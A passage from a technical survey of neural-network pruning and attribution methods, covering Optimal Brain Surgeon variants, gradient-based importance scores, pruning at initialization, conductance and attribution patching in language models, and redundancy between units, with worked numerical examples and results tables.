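The method also worked on somewhat larger problems. On three benchmark tasks, the MONK's problems, it cut networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4 without changing their accuracy. The original networks had been trained with weight decay, so they were not especially wasteful. Hassibi and Stork then reduced a version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, this time retraining between rounds. Its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

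Hassibi and Stork call it "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to undo many wrong deletions. This is true of the XOR network, which has hardly any spare capacity, but less clearly true of modern networks. Asiaee's randomly pruned image classifier, for example, recovered fully after ten passes through its training data.

### Repairing one layer at a time

Recent work applies the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes this version, which replaces the network's loss with the average squared difference between a layer's outputs before and after pruning.

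This substitution removes two of the original assumptions. If a layer outputs weighted sums of its inputs, the difference is exactly quadratic in the weights. The difference is also 0 before any weights are deleted, so its slope there is exactly 0 even if training stopped early. The Hessian is also much smaller, because it depends only on the average products of pairs of inputs and is the same for every output of the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has about 17 million entries instead of 280 trillion. However, a small change in a layer's output may still greatly affect the network's answer, and this score does not measure that effect.

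The 2026 study uses this approximation for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. The best-known descendant for language models is SparseGPT, and *ROSE* (2026) is a variant that changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes weights. *ROSE* notes that repeatedly inverting the Hessian, as the original procedure does, takes too much computation for large models.

*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) removes some of a weight matrix's singular values, rather than individual weights, and uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to adjust the rest. Singular values are the numbers that multiply each pattern when a matrix is written as a sum of simple patterns. Unlike the layer-wise version, the method starts from the model's own loss, so it has to assume that training has brought the model close to a minimum.

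### Why first-order scores vanish, and how squaring helps

First-order scores take less computation, but they are zero for every weight at a minimum of the loss, as in the four-unit network. A unit's gradient times its activation is also zero there, because it equals the sum of g × w over the unit's outgoing connections.

However, only the average over the data has to be zero. Suppose the product of gradient and activation is +0.4 on half the images and −0.4 on the other half. The average is 0, but the average absolute value is 0.4 and the average square is 0.16. Molchanov et al. (2016) therefore took the absolute value of the product for each image before averaging. If the products follow a bell curve centred on 0, this average is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it measures how much the unit's effect on the loss varies from image to image.

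Another reason for squaring the gradient comes from the Fisher information. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, the Fisher information is the average, over examples, of the products of gradient entries. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average squared gradient equals the average second derivative.

We can check this with a model that has one learned number, b, and predicts rain with probability 1/(1 + e^(−b)). Suppose it rains on 80% of days and training has brought the prediction to 0.8. The gradient is −0.2 on a rainy day and 0.8 on a dry one, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average square is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The second derivative is 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.16.

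Replacing h with the average of g² in Optimal Brain Damage gives ½ × the average of (gw)². So squaring gw on each example and then averaging gives the same ranking as Optimal Brain Damage with the Fisher approximation, and it needs only first derivatives. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) makes the same connection for its squared score.

Squaring does not help when the network fits every example exactly, as the four-unit network does. With a squared-error loss, the squared score also gives most weight to the examples the network gets wrong. This problem led Mozer and Smolensky to score units with the absolute error. Hassibi and Stork avoid it by building their Hessian from derivatives of the network's output instead of its loss, which leaves the error out.

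### How well the estimates match measured removal

Both studies by Molchanov and colleagues compared their estimates with the damage from zeroing one filter at a time. In the 2016 study, gradient times activation had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured damage within a layer of the VGG-16 bird classifier. The correlation was 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage, 0.56 for mean activation and 0.27 for the size of the weights.

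Across layers, the raw first-order score did poorly, with a correlation of only 0.14. Dividing each layer's scores by their L2 norm raised the correlation to 0.73. Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.65 without this normalization. On AlexNet with ImageNet, Optimal Brain Damage had a correlation of 0.72 across layers, compared with 0.55 for the first-order score, but in this implementation it took 30 times as long to compute.

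The 2019 version puts a gate like those in *Skeletonization* on each filter's output and squares the gradient with respect to it. The table gives rank correlations with measured damage across all the layers tested, using a few thousand ImageNet images:

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, gate after batch normalisation | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| First-order, summed over the filter's weights | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
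| First-order, the 2016 version | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Size of the filter's weights | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Batch-normalisation scale factor | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |

Some of these differences come from how the scores compare between layers. Within a typical DenseNet layer, weight magnitude had a correlation of 0.737, compared with 0.849 for the gate score. Magnitude is therefore a fair guide to which filters to remove within one layer of this network, but a poor one for choosing which layers to remove them from.

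The position of the gate can matter more than the choice between first and second derivatives. In ResNet-18, the first-order score had a correlation of 0.924 when the gate was placed after batch normalisation and 0.295 when it was placed before. The second-order score's correlation fell from 0.957 to 0.286. This is probably because batch normalisation cancels any change in the scale of a channel. Slightly changing the value of a gate placed before it therefore has almost no effect, even though setting the gate to zero removes the channel.

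Squaring the gradient separately for each image, instead of averaging it over a batch first, raised the correlation for the badly placed gate from 0.295 to 0.900, because the effects on single images had been cancelling out in the average. For the well-placed gate, the same change made no difference overall, and it lowered the correlation in the first convolution of each block from 0.955 to 0.775. Squaring per image therefore corrects for cancellation but doesn't improve the estimate in general.

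A good correlation also didn't guarantee good pruning. Optimal Brain Damage had a correlation of 0.901 in ResNet-18 but pruned it badly. Molchanov and colleagues had squared its scores to calculate the correlation, but kept the sign for pruning, as in the original method. Some second derivatives in a deep network are negative, so the signed method first deletes the filters it scores as harmful, and they found that deleting these filters made the network unstable. In a much smaller network, the signed method did almost as well as measured removal.

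Recomputing the scores between removals also helped. Molchanov and colleagues removed filters from ResNet-101 in batches of 100, with some training between batches, and reached an error of 24.62% on ImageNet. When they removed 10,000 filters in one step and then retrained, the error was 25.3%. A lighter version of the gradual procedure removed 30% of the parameters and raised the error by only 0.02 percentage points.

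### Scores computed before training

All of these methods need a trained network, so they reduce the computation needed to run it but not to train it. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) scores the weights while they are still random, deletes the lowest-scoring ones, and trains only the rest. It puts the same kind of gate on each weight, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate equals g × w. The score is the absolute value of this derivative divided by the sum of the absolute values for all weights, though the division doesn't affect the ranking. One batch of about 100 examples is enough to compute the scores.

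An untrained network is nowhere near a minimum, so the gradient hasn't vanished. But Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, question whether the loss is worth preserving at that stage, when the network is no better than chance. They would rather preserve its ability to learn. The squared length of the gradient is the rate at which a small training step reduces the loss, and deleting a weight changes it by about

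−2 × w × (Hg)

where Hg is the weight's entry in the product of the Hessian and the gradient. Software can compute this product without building the Hessian. Their method, GraSP, deletes the weights for which the change is most positive, or least negative. Wang and colleagues removed 80% of VGG-16's weights this way before training it on ImageNet, and lost 1.6 points of accuracy.

They also noticed that SNIP tended to delete nearly all the weights in one layer when it removed 99% of the network. If one layer in a simple chain of layers loses all its weights, no information gets through and the network can't learn. According to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), de Jorge and colleagues found that SNIP did worse than random deletion when removing a very large share of the weights.

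### Why a whole layer can disappear

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, traced this failure to a property of any score of the form

(derivative of R with respect to w) × w

where R is the loss or any other number computed from the network's output. The property follows from the fact that rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor c, as described earlier, leaves the network's output unchanged. The derivative of R with respect to c is therefore 0. At c = 1, that derivative is the total score of the incoming weights and bias minus the total score of the outgoing weights. The two totals must be equal.

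In a plain network without biases, every layer has the same total score. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 1,000,000, and each has a total of 1. The average score is 0.001 in the small layer and 0.000001 in the large one, because more weights share the same total. An engineer who ranks all the weights together and deletes the lowest-scoring ones will delete mostly from the large layer, and may empty it before touching the small one, even though its low average doesn't show that the network needs it less.

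SNIP and GraSP change the formula slightly, but Tanaka and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a VGG-19 network, where both methods emptied the largest layer first. Other scores failed at different layers, with random deletion emptying the smallest first and magnitude emptying the widest.

The remedy is to delete a few weights at a time and rescore after each round. As a layer shrinks, its total score is divided among fewer weights, so their scores rise and they are less likely to be deleted in the next round. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this never empties a layer if that can be avoided, provided that all scores are positive, every layer has the same total score, and no round deletes too much. Their method, SynFlow, meets these conditions by replacing every weight with its absolute value and using an input of all 1s. In a plain network, the resulting score is the path score that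 Gonon and colleagues used, and computing it requires no data.

SynFlow normally prunes in 100 rounds, so to keep 1% of the weights, it deletes about 4.5% of the remaining ones in each round. Across 12 combinations of image classifier and dataset, it gave the best accuracy when the pruned network was at least 32 times smaller than the original. SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better when fewer weights were removed. Repeating SNIP over many rounds delayed the deletion of an entire layer but didn't prevent it.

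### Choosing layers instead of weights

A method can avoid deleting all of a layer's weights and still fail to identify which weights in it matter. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested for this in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020). They counted how many weights each method would delete from each layer, then deleted the same number from that layer at random. If the method had identified the right weights, this shuffling should have lowered the accuracy after training.

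When SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude were applied before training, shuffling which weights to delete within each layer left accuracy the same or improved it. The useful output of these methods was therefore the share of weights to delete from each layer. Shuffling did lower accuracy when the smallest weights of a trained network were deleted, so the choice of individual weights mattered in that case.

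The early scores also allowed less pruning. On VGG-16 with small images, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random deletion and 93.1% for pruning by magnitude after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the early methods could remove more weights than random deletion without losing accuracy.

Pruning before training is at least part of the problem. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude after some training, accuracy rose and shuffling began to lower it. But the pruned networks matched the full one only when pruning was delayed until nearly halfway through training, and in some cases not even then.

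## Tracing one prediction through a hidden unit: conductance and related scores

The derivative scores in the last section estimate how deleting a part would change the loss, usually averaged over many inputs. But people often want to explain a single prediction, such as why a classifier labelled a picture "dog". To do that, researchers take derivatives of the network's output, rather than its loss, for that input and credit each hidden unit with part of the output.

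### From gradients to conductance

Let F be the output of interest, such as the score for "dog", and let y be the activation of a hidden unit. The simplest score multiplies the activation by the slope of the output with respect to it:

gradient times activation = y × ∂F/∂y

This is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the unit were set to 0. It uses the slope at the actual input, which can be misleading. If a bath is full to the overflow, opening the tap further doesn't raise the water level, so the slope is zero, even though all the water came from the tap.

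Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed for scoring inputs such as pixels, measures slopes along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The score for pixel i is

integrated gradient = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

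The integral is the average slope along the path, so each pixel gets the distance it moved times the average slope.

Two scores extend this idea to hidden units. Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the average slope of the output with respect to the unit:

internal influence = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα

Conductance, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, also includes how the unit responds to the pixels:

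conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Each term in the sum is one pixel's contribution to the output through the unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues used these terms to show which parts of a picture affect the output through a given filter. In the image classifier Inception, one filter picked out glare and another red regions, in pictures of different classes.

### Why the conductances of a layer add up

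The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the input x minus the output for the baseline x′. This property is called completeness, and the proof uses only the chain rule.

1. The total change in the output is the sum of its small changes along the path, so F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ dF/dα dα.
2. As α grows, pixel i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Therefore dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.
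3. The pixels affect the output only through the units yⱼ of the layer, so ∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂yⱼ × ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ.
4. Substituting step 3 into steps 2 and 1, and collecting the terms for each unit, gives the sum of the units' conductances.

Step 3 fails if some connections skip the layer, because the total then omits the part of the change that travels along those connections.

The first example network had inputs of 2 and 1, hidden activations of 2 for A and 1 for B, outgoing weights of 2.5 and 1, and an output of 6. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the output starts at 0. A's activation rises from 0 to 2, which adds 5 to the output, and B's rises from 0 to 1, which adds 1. The conductances of A and B are therefore 5 and 1, which add up to the output of 6.

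### A faster way to compute it

The original formula needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that most of this work is unnecessary. By the chain rule, the sum over pixels is just the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path:

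Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ = dy/dα

Total conductance is therefore

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

This is integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations take as the input changes. In practice, we divide the path into n steps and add up the slope at each step times the change in activation:

conductance ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) × (yₖ − yₖ₋₁)

Computing these numbers for every unit in the layer takes one forward and one backward pass per step. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version neuron integrated gradients. It gives the same total for each unit, but it doesn't show how much of that total came from each pixel.

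The hidden layer's path is usually curved, and replacing it with a straight line changes the answer. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which the output is the product of two inputs, x₁ × x₂, which both move from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits each input with ½. Suppose one hidden unit computes y₁ = x₁², the other copies x₂, and the output is √y₁ × y₂. Each unit depends on just one input, so each should also get ½, and conductance gives that result. A straight line between the starting and final activations gives the first unit ⅓ and the second ⅔. (The paper gives ⅔ for the first unit because it omits a factor of ½, but its conclusion still holds.)

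This example is part of a more general argument by Dhamdhere and colleagues. They show that if a score is complete, gives 0 to units that don't affect the output, and combines linearly when outputs do, it must come from integrating slopes along a path or from a weighted combination of such integrals. The proof covers only inputs that move in discrete steps within a bounded range. A fourth condition, that hidden units and the inputs they depend on get matching credit, rules out any single path that doesn't depend on the layers below. Conductance meets all four conditions, but Dhamdhere and colleagues don't prove that it is the only score that does.

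### Three small cases

Dhamdhere and colleagues use three tiny networks to show how the other scores can fail. Each has one input x, one hidden unit y and one output z, and the baseline is x = 0. The first two formulas below correct misprints in the paper.

- **Saturation:** y = 2x and z = min(y, 1), with x = 1. The output stops rising once y reaches 1.
- **Overshoot:** y = x and z = max(y − 1, 0), with x = 1.1. The output starts rising only once y passes 1.
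- **Sign reversal:** y = −x and z = y, with x = 1.

| | Saturation | Overshoot | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output from the baseline | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Activation | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

In the saturation case, y ends at 2, where the slope is 0, so gradient times activation gives the unit a score of 0. Conductance also includes the earlier part of the path, where the slope was 1 as y rose from 0 to 1. In the overshoot case, the slope at the end is 1, and gradient times activation treats the slope as if it had been 1 all the way from 0, while conductance counts only the last 0.1 of y's rise.

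Conductance matches the change in output in every case because it is complete, and a complete score for the only unit in a layer must equal the whole change. The cases therefore show that the other scores aren't complete, but they don't test how well conductance divides credit among several units.

Internal influence measures slope, which is positive here because raising y would raise the output at a rate of 1. Conductance multiplies the slope by the change in activation, and it is negative because y fell from 0 to −1. The sign reversal therefore doesn't show that internal influence is wrong, either. The slope is useful for deciding which way to push a unit to raise the output, and conductance for explaining how the output reached its current value.

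A more serious problem is that internal influence depends on the scale of a unit's activation, which makes it a poor way to rank units against one another. If we rescale a ReLU unit, as described earlier, so that its activation is 10 times as large, its internal influence falls to a tenth. Its conductance doesn't change, because the smaller slope and the larger change in activation cancel.

### How the scores compare in trained networks

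Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of removing units in two networks. For each of 100 images, they took the ten Inception filters with the highest conductance, silenced them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the score for the top label. They repeated this for the other scores and ran a similar test on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each score and the effect of removal.

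| Score | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

They discount the result for gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step, so the test favours that score. This is a good reason not to use the test to decide which score best shares credit for a prediction. But gradient times activation estimates the effect of removing one filter, so its high correlation is an advantage for someone who wants to know that effect. Severe saturation and overshoot must also have been uncommon among the filters tested, or the correlation would have been lower.

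The low figures for the other two scores, activation and internal influence, are easier to interpret. Activation doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues say internal influence correlates negatively because it leaves out the numbers that represent words in the review classifier, and those numbers are mostly negative.

They also removed filters in order of conductance until Inception's prediction changed, which took an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. Conductance therefore finds filters that the prediction depends on. The test doesn't show whether it finds them better than gradient times activation does, because the paper gives no such figure for that score.

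Conductance did better than gradient times activation in a different kind of test. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five breeds of dog, and used each score to pick the filters that mattered most for those classes. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of those filters alone. The table shows its accuracy on new images, averaged over the four sets, where guessing would give about 20%.

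| Filters picked | Activation | Gradient times activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.52% | 56.94% | 48.50% | 68.85% |
| 10 | 48.51% | 76.01% | 62.23% | 81.58% |
| 15 | 55.81% | 79.74% | 71.37% | 85.99% |
| 20 | 60.45% | 84.39% | 72.50% | 87.79% |

Conductance's advantage over gradient times activation is 12 points with five filters and about three with 20. In a similar test that sorted questions by answer type, conductance led by 13 points with five filters but by only one with ten, or about six of the 566 test questions. The tests also measure how well a filter's activation predicts the class, which doesn't show that the network uses the filter, as with the aeroplane unit described earlier.

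Shrikumar and colleagues found no advantage for conductance over a simpler score in a digit classifier. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Conductance had an average error of 457.9 in the first convolutional layer and 255.5 in the second. Multiplying a single gradient by the difference in activation did equally well, with errors of 457.3 and 255.3, and took 14 seconds instead of 564. They warn that this result may not hold elsewhere, because the single gradient can fail when units saturate.

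A third method, DeepLIFT, had the lowest errors, 422.2 and 145.7, and took 15 seconds. It passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network using its own rules instead of gradients. But its scores can depend on how the network is written. Suppose an output is the product of two hidden units, and DeepLIFT gives each of them ½. If we replace one of them with two units that each output its square root, the product stays the same, but Dhamdhere and colleagues show that each of the three units now gets ⅓. The conductance of the unit we left alone would still be ½.

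### Choosing the baseline input

Conductance explains why the output differs from the output for the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the question. In the first example network, replacing the baseline of 0 and 0 with inputs of 1 and 2 gives these results:

| Baseline inputs | Baseline output | Conductance of A | Conductance of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
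| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 1 |

B's activation is 1 on the actual input. That is 1 more than on the old baseline but 4 less than on the new one, so its conductance changes sign. Both values are correct, because B contributes to the output's rise from 0 to 6 but works against the rise from 5 to 6.

A unit whose activation stays constant along the path gets no credit. In the four-unit network, A always outputs 10 and adds 1 to every network output. If its activation is also 10 at the baseline and at every point in between, its conductance is 0, although setting A's activation to 0 would change the prediction. When the baseline is a black image, the same can happen to a unit that detects darkness.

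Another problem is that inputs along the path may be unlike anything the network saw in training. For example, the input halfway between a black image and a photograph is a dim version of the photograph. Using more steps doesn't fix this, but it reduces the error from approximating the integral. In the saturation case, the conductance is 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25, while the exact value is 1. This error is easy to detect because, by completeness, the layer's scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′).

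The best baseline usually matches the question. A black image is reasonable for asking what produced any evidence of a dog, but it's less useful for asking why the network chose "dog" over "wolf". With text, researchers can often use a second prompt as the baseline, one that differs only in the detail they care about.

### Attribution patching in language models

Suppose a language model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and we want to know which components use the name of the city. Activation patching, the counterfactual replacement described earlier, runs the model on this prompt but gives one component the activation it had on a prompt about Beijing, where the answer is "China". Each component needs a separate run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token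 prompt.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

Here, a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and the slope is computed on the original prompt. If the component outputs several numbers, the formula multiplies each difference by its own slope and adds the results. With a′ = 0, the estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed, so it can fail in the same ways.

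Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. An attention head gives each position in the text a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. When one position already has nearly all of it, small changes to the head's inputs barely change the shares. Suppose the share is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and s is 6, so the share is 0.998. If patching lowers s to −2, the share falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

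The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −1 instead of −0.9, an error of about 11%, the estimated total is 0 and the component looks unimportant.

The improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. It recomputes the attention shares exactly and uses slopes only for the steps after that, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's gradient, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would reveal the direct effect of 1.

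Kramár and colleagues recommend using these estimates to choose which components to actually patch. Estimates that are too high then do little harm because patching exposes them, but a component whose estimate is too low may never be tested. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. In models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other approaches they compared, and AtP\* improved on it.

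### Better slopes

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the slope with a different coefficient, ρ:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

The backward pass that computes ρ treats some quantities that vary with the input as constants, such as the divisor in layer normalisation. Many language models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, which multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x. RelP holds this factor constant too. For an activation function f, the factor is f(x)/x, which is also the average slope of f between 0 and x. RelP therefore uses an average slope instead of the slope at x, much as integrated gradients does, but without the extra passes.

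The table shows how closely each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching on 100 prompts where the model has to name the person who receives something. Every layer adds its output to the running total.

| Model | Method | Running total | Attention layers | Neuron layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 small | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
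| GPT-2 large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 large | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Gemma2-2B | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2-7B | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

Across all eight models, RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. But neither method was reliable for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, and RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture. The experiment also patched the outputs of whole layers, which is a much larger change than patching one neuron's output, so a straight-line estimate is more likely to fail. The correlation of 0.006 therefore doesn't mean that attribution patching is useless for the single neurons and heads that Kramár and colleagues studied.

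### Estimating and correcting the error

The Taylor expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage also describes the error in attribution patching. If δ = a′ − a, and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation, then

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ to detect unreliable estimates and to correct them. Their reliability score is the absolute value of this term divided by the absolute value of the original estimate. If the score is far below 1, the estimate is probably sound, but if it is near 1, the error could be as large as the estimate. Computing the term takes about three times as long as a backward pass, so they correct the estimates only for components that the score flags.

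In the saturated attention example, the curvature term is −0.08 and the original estimate is −0.02, so the reliability score is about 4, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. But adding the curvature term gives only −0.10, while the true change is −0.88. The curve is almost flat at the starting point, so even its curvature there is little help in predicting the drop. Zhang and Wang divide large changes into steps and apply the correction at each one. Four steps give −0.95 in this example. With five steps, the method reduced the error by up to 82% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

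They also found that the correction has to use the curvature of the whole network, which was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based only on the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang observed that on a given prompt, the estimation errors for many components have the same sign. They actually patch a small sample of components, find the median error, and shift all the untested estimates by that amount. If the sampled estimates are too low by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, for example, they add 0.02 to the rest. They use the remaining measurements to test the components with the largest estimates.

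With 256 measurements per layer, this correction reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to test only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Shifting the estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The correction makes little difference for finding only the ten most important neurons, since both approaches found nearly all of them.

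Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts and using it to correct the component's average effect on new prompts. On prompts that ask for facts, the correction cut the error by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On prompts that ask who receives something, it raised the error by 52% in one of them (Qwen2.5-7B), probably because the earlier measurements were skewed towards components with large estimates.

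Attribution patching may work well in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with activation patching in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other kind of change, but the measured effect was negative. Before relying on attribution patching in a new kind of model, researchers should run activation patching on a sample of its components, including some with low estimates.

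## Parts that can stand in for one another: redundancy and shared credit

Most of the scores so far measure the importance of one part while the rest of the network stays in place. Two parts that do the same job can then both look dispensable, as B and C did in the four-unit network, even though deleting both hurts the network's performance significantly.

Scoring units one at a time can also overstate their importance. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe two units whose effects cancel at the output. If one adds 5 whenever the other subtracts 5, removing either changes the output by 5, so both look important, although removing the pair would change nothing. Deleting one unit at a time and rescoring won't remove the pair, because the first deletion always looks too harmful.

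### Why the scores don't add up

Both mistakes can arise even in a first-order estimate. Let e₁ and e₂ be the estimated changes in the loss from deleting two filters. A common pruning score is the square of each estimate, and pruners usually add the squares to judge a group. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, point out that the same estimate for the pair is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

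If two filters each have an effect of 0.3, the squared effects add up to 0.18, but the score for the pair is 0.36. If the effects are 0.3 and −0.3, the squares still add up to 0.18, but the score for the pair is 0. The sum of the squares leaves out twice the product of the two effects, and a group of 100 filters has 4,950 such terms, one for each pair.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether summed importance scores predict the effect of removing groups of filters from VGG-13, trained on small images from 100 classes. Across 100 trials, they removed random groups and compared the summed scores with the squared change in loss. The correlation fell to nearly zero as the groups grew from 10% to 40% of the network. Scores that are reliable for single filters can therefore be almost useless for predicting the effect of removing a large group.

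### Units with matching outputs

Sietsma and Dow proposed a direct way to look for redundancy in 1988. The designer runs the training examples through the network, records each unit's output, and looks for three patterns:

- If a unit's output never changes, the designer deletes it and adjusts the biases in the next layer.
- If two units always give the same output, the designer deletes one and adds its outgoing weights to the other's.
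- If two on/off units always give opposite outputs, one of them can again do the work of both.

For the third pattern, suppose one unit outputs y, the other outputs 1 − y, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 2. Together they contribute 3y + 2(1 − y) = y + 2, so the designer can delete the second unit, reduce the first one's weight to 1, and add 2 to the bias.

Sietsma and Dow's second stage removes units that no single other unit duplicates. For example, a layer needs only two on/off units to tell four examples apart, because two units have four possible combinations of outputs, so a third unit can be removed. But removing it can make the next layer's task harder. That layer might now have to compute XOR, which one simple unit can't do, so the procedure sometimes has to add a layer.

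Two units' outputs rarely match exactly, so researchers have to choose how similar they must be to count as a match. A match also holds only for the inputs tested, and two units that agree on every training example may disagree on a new one. Comparing outputs misses backups too, because in self-repair a second attention head may start to compensate only after the first is removed, and the two heads' outputs may differ in an ordinary run.

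### Merging units with similar weights

Two units with the same incoming weights and bias give the same output on every input. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore compare weights instead of outputs. To delete unit j, they add its outgoing weight aⱼ to the outgoing weight aᵢ of a similar unit i.

If the incoming weights differ slightly, the merge introduces an error of aⱼ times the difference between the two activations. ReLU and sigmoid functions never change faster than their input does, so the difference in activations can't exceed the difference in the weighted sums. This gives a limit on the squared error:

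squared error ≤ aⱼ² × ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖² × ‖X‖²

Here W is a unit's list of incoming weights, including its bias, X is the input, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, its L2 norm. The input's length is the same for every pair of units, so Srinivas and Babu drop it and score each pair by

saliency = aⱼ² × ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖²

When the units feed several outputs, the score uses the average of aⱼ² over those outputs. A pair scores low if the two units are alike or if the one to delete has little influence.

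Suppose a network without biases has two units, P and Q. P has incoming weights of 1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Q has incoming weights of 1 and 1.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. With inputs of 2 and 1, P's activation is 4 and Q's is 3.9, so the output is 3 × 4 + 0.5 × 3.9 = 13.95.

| Change | Saliency | New output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Q without merging | – | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1.95 |
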